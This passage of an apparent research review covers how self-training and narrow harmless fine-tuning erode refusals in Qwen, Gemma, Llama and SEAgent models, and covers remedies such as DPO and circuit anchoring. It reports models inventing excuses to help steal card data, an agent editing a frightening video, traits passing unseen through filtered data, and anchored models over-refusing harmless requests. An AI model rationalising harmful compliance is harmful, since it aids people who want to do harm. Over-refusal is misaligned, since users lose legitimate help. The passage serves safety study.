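Counting how often a model refuses harmful requests is easier than establishing its goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave such requests to four Qwen models from the Absolute Zero experiments, before and after self-training. The Llama model that wrote the "uh-oh" trace was not among them. All four became less safe, although they had practised only on questions about short Python programs.

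### Four Absolute Zero models before and after training

HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) each cover many kinds of harm, and their score is the share of responses that a judging model classifies as safe. The two coder models were also tested on RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious software and is scored by the share of requests the model refuses. The table gives each score before and after self-training, in percent.

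| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The drops of 4.5 to 7.8 points on HarmBench equal 18 to 31 requests out of 400, so any one drop could be partly due to chance. The drops on SALAD-Bench are similar in size but were measured on more than 50 times as many questions.

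The change in the coding results was far larger. The 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards, and the 14B coder went from 52 refusals to eight. But a response counts as a refusal only if the model declines and writes no code. Irrelevant code, or a program full of empty placeholders, counts against the model just as working malware does. After hundreds of training steps on Python, a model may just be more likely to write code in response to any request. The scores show that the coders refused less often, but they don't measure whether the coders could build what the requests asked for.

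A change of prompt probably doesn't explain this gap, though it could produce one like it because base models are sensitive to format. The paper describes one chat template for the three general tests and another for RedCode-Gen, with no separate versions for before and after self-training.

Absolute Zero started with base models that had little or no training in refusing requests. They already gave unsafe responses to roughly a third of HarmBench prompts, and self-training made them less cautious.

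Shao, Ren and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps, repeating HarmBench every ten steps to see when safety declined. The safe rate fell gradually over the whole run, which suggests that the decline came from the accumulation of many updates more than from a few bad tasks.

The change was larger in SEAgent, an agent with 7 billion weights that operates a computer by clicking and typing. SEAgent practises on tasks from a "curriculum generator", which makes them harder as the agent improves. The agent completed something unsafe in 39.5% of 140 risky situations before self-training and 55.3% after. With phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In one case, the trained agent started editing for a user who wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent had refused harmful instructions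 of this kind.

Some of that increase comes from skill, since an agent must be able to finish a task to finish it unsafely, and training raised SEAgent's success rate in one video player from 11.8% to 35.3%. However, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to act unsafely, regardless of whether it succeeded, and that measure rose in most categories too.

### Models that began with strong refusals

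Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They ran 500 steps of self-training with each of two methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, which uses GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning. They then measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. With EVOL-RL, the rates were:

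| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced the same pattern. The Qwen model went along with about 30 in 100 harmful requests, up from one. Most of the decline in safety came in the first 200 steps, and it slowed after that. With continued training for 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's refusal rate fell to 61.2%.

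This result is more worrying than the first because people use models of this kind, and because these models were much safer before self-training. On this evidence, a developer who trained a finished assistant on coding problems it generated itself would get a model that solves problems better but is much less able to refuse harmful requests.

### Harmless tasks from other sources

It doesn't follow that the self-generated tasks are to blame. Models also lose refusals after ordinary training on harmless material that people selected.

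*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models trained on mathematics, science or code. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. One model, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, none of which contained the excuses it later produced for answering harmful requests.

The title refers to the models' excuses for answering harmful requests. When asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1 reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and then helped. Such reasoning accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still recognise harm, since they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly.

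Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses affect compliance. Whenever s1.1 wrote one, they had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with complying and weakened one associated with classifying a request as harmful. The rewritten sentences changed neither by much. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harmfulness pattern after an excuse, refusals came back.

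Many of these models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the training method may affect safety more than the subject of the training data does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on curated mathematics and coding problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by about 3 points on average.

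Their explanation starts from the ideal result of RLVR with a KL penalty, which has the same form as the ideal model behind DPO, with the chance of success as the reward. Training makes successful ways of responding more common. If these are as safe as the others, average safety stays the same. Suppose a model responds half the time in a cautious style that is safe 90% of the time, and half the time in an eager style that is safe 50% of the time, so that 70% of its responses are safe overall. If both styles solve problems equally well, this rate doesn't change. If the eager style solves more problems and grows to 80% of responses, the rate falls to 58%.

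Under the theory, whether RLVR makes a model less safe depends on a condition that has to be tested by experiment. The models Yong and Bach list include two groups that they describe as trained with reinforcement learning alone, and these also became less safe. The two papers used different models and requests, so I would not treat either result as the general rule.

One of Cho and colleagues' comparisons resembles the Absolute Zero experiment because it starts from the same plain Qwen2.5-7B. After RLVR on human-written mathematics problems, the model's share of harmful answers rose on four of five sets of requests and stayed level on the fifth. Across all 1,418 requests, it rose from about 26% to 29%. Absolute Zero raised the same model's share of unsafe answers by 4.5 percentage points on HarmBench and 6.2 on SALAD-Bench. The increase looks somewhat larger with self-generated tasks, but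 the two experiments used different requests, and Absolute Zero also left out the KL penalty.

### The missing control

To look for the cause, Shao, Ren and colleagues read the problems and solutions that the 7B coder had generated during Absolute Zero, and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing harmful in them. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original coder on the correctly solved tasks. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning. The same kind of material lowered the score more under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning, which fits Cho and colleagues' results. But both versions learned from self-generated tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-generation from the effect of practising code.

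Liu, Fu and Ho didn't train a version on curated tasks either. Training two copies of one model, one on programs it generates and the other on programs people wrote, would settle whether self-generation causes the loss of refusals. Both copies would train for the same number of steps with the same update method and rewards, and Python would check their answers. If refusals fell equally in both, self-generation wouldn't be the problem. SALAD-Bench would suit this experiment better than HarmBench, because a two-point difference is hard to detect with HarmBench's 400 requests. The experiment would also need several random seeds.

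Until someone reports such a comparison, the safest reading is that further training on narrow, harmless tasks tends to make models refuse less often, and that self-training is one example of this.

### What self-generation could add

Self-training removes one safeguard, the chance to check training data in advance. A developer with a fixed dataset can read it, filter it and test a small model on it before the main run. In Absolute Zero, the model writes its tasks during training, and they depend on what it has learned so far, so the developer can check them only as they arrive. But inspection would have helped little with the four Qwen models, because their tasks looked harmless.

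Training data can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, "subliminal learning", in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later examined it in detail. In these experiments, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the remaining lists. Although the student never sees the instruction, it becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

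This matters for self-training because filters select text by its content. Even in STaR, where only text carries over between rounds, a model that picked up an unwanted trait might transmit it through its correct solutions, which an answer check would accept. This is a conjecture, since the experiments with numbers did not include a self-training loop.

The effect looks fragile in Nief and colleagues' results. When they trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its default system prompt, its preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they left that prompt out of the test, the preference reached at most 13.1%. Using a prompt that named ChatGPT in both training and testing raised it to as much as 97.9%. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized LoRA adapter, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1.

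SEAL's inner loop does use LoRA, so the finding doesn't rule out the effect for every method in this report. It also doesn't explain why Cloud and colleagues saw strong, consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service fine-tunes models.

### Lost refusals and harmful aims

All the safety tests of Absolute Zero above begin with a person asking for something harmful. Failing them shows that a model has become more willing to comply with such requests, which may make it dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to do harm. It doesn't show that the model has acquired a harmful aim that it acts on unprompted.

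Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiments are closer to the second case because their models gave disturbing answers to innocent questions. Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking a more concerning form of the same problem because it follows from harmless training. But they measured compliance, and the model in their example invents a good motive for the user without expressing a bad one of its own. SEAgent's trouble with phishing sites is a loss of caution rather than a hostile aim.

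Conversely, a model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still mislead people who ask it for ordinary advice. Neither study of Absolute Zero reports a test for misleading advice.

Agents can also become less safe without training. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in agents that stored notes on harmless tasks. The agents' weights stayed fixed, and the cause was what the agents read.

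### Restoring refusals afterwards

The simplest remedy is to do safety training after the self-training loop ends. Shao, Ren and colleagues took the plain 7B model after Absolute Zero and trained it with DPO on 1,000 pairs of responses from an existing safety dataset. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. They conclude that this is not enough to restore the original level, but the remaining gap is five safe responses out of 400, which could easily be chance.

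The paper doesn't report trying safety training on the harder case, the coding model that stopped refusing to write malware. Safety training also brings back human supervision, which self-training was meant to reduce.

Yong and Bach added examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and trained the model again from the start. With as few as 50 added examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did no worse in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping, but the model refused anyway. This was supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, and a self-training loop that keeps changing the model might need such examples throughout.

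Self-play can also provide safety training. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a method that replays past attacks the model handled badly, so that it learns to resist them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses three roles and notes that it remains hard to make a model safer without making it less useful.

### Anchoring the features behind refusals

Liu, Fu and Ho try to prevent the loss of safety. Their method finds the parts of a model's internal activity that produce refusals and penalises changes to them during training.

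To find those parts, they use transcoders, small added networks that break a layer's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in it would have. They do this on 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and keep the features that matter in all three, which make up 1.2% to 1.8% of the total.

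Switching off the selected features in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while switching off randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. So the selected features help cause refusals, but they aren't the whole mechanism, because the model still refused almost half the requests without them.

During self-training, each update then maximises

$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)$$

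The first term is the usual objective, such as Absolute Zero's. The second measures how far the chosen features have moved from their original activity on a set of reference prompts, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. In a simplified version, a feature whose activity has gone from $\mu_0$ to $\mu$, with typical variation $\sigma$, adds

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, a drop from 4 to 3 incurs a penalty of 0.5, and a drop from 4 to 2 incurs a penalty of 2, so the penalty grows faster than the size of the change. All the other features can change without penalty.

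| Model and length of training | Refusals without anchoring | Refusals with anchoring | Capability without | Capability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The loss in capability is under half a point. The more conventional approach of using a separate model to penalise unsafe outputs preserved less safety and reduced the gains in reasoning.

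A stronger anchor also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers report only that it refuses fewer than 18% of them at the setting they recommend, and a rate close to that would make an assistant much less useful.

The paper gives $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, although its test of different values shows refusals reaching only about 90% at 0.5. It also reports the same figure, 69.85%, for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B after training without an anchor. That may be a coincidence, but the results need independent replication.

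Anchoring needs a model that already refuses reliably, which rules out the base models that Absolute Zero originally used. It also protects only the behaviour that researchers have located in advance.
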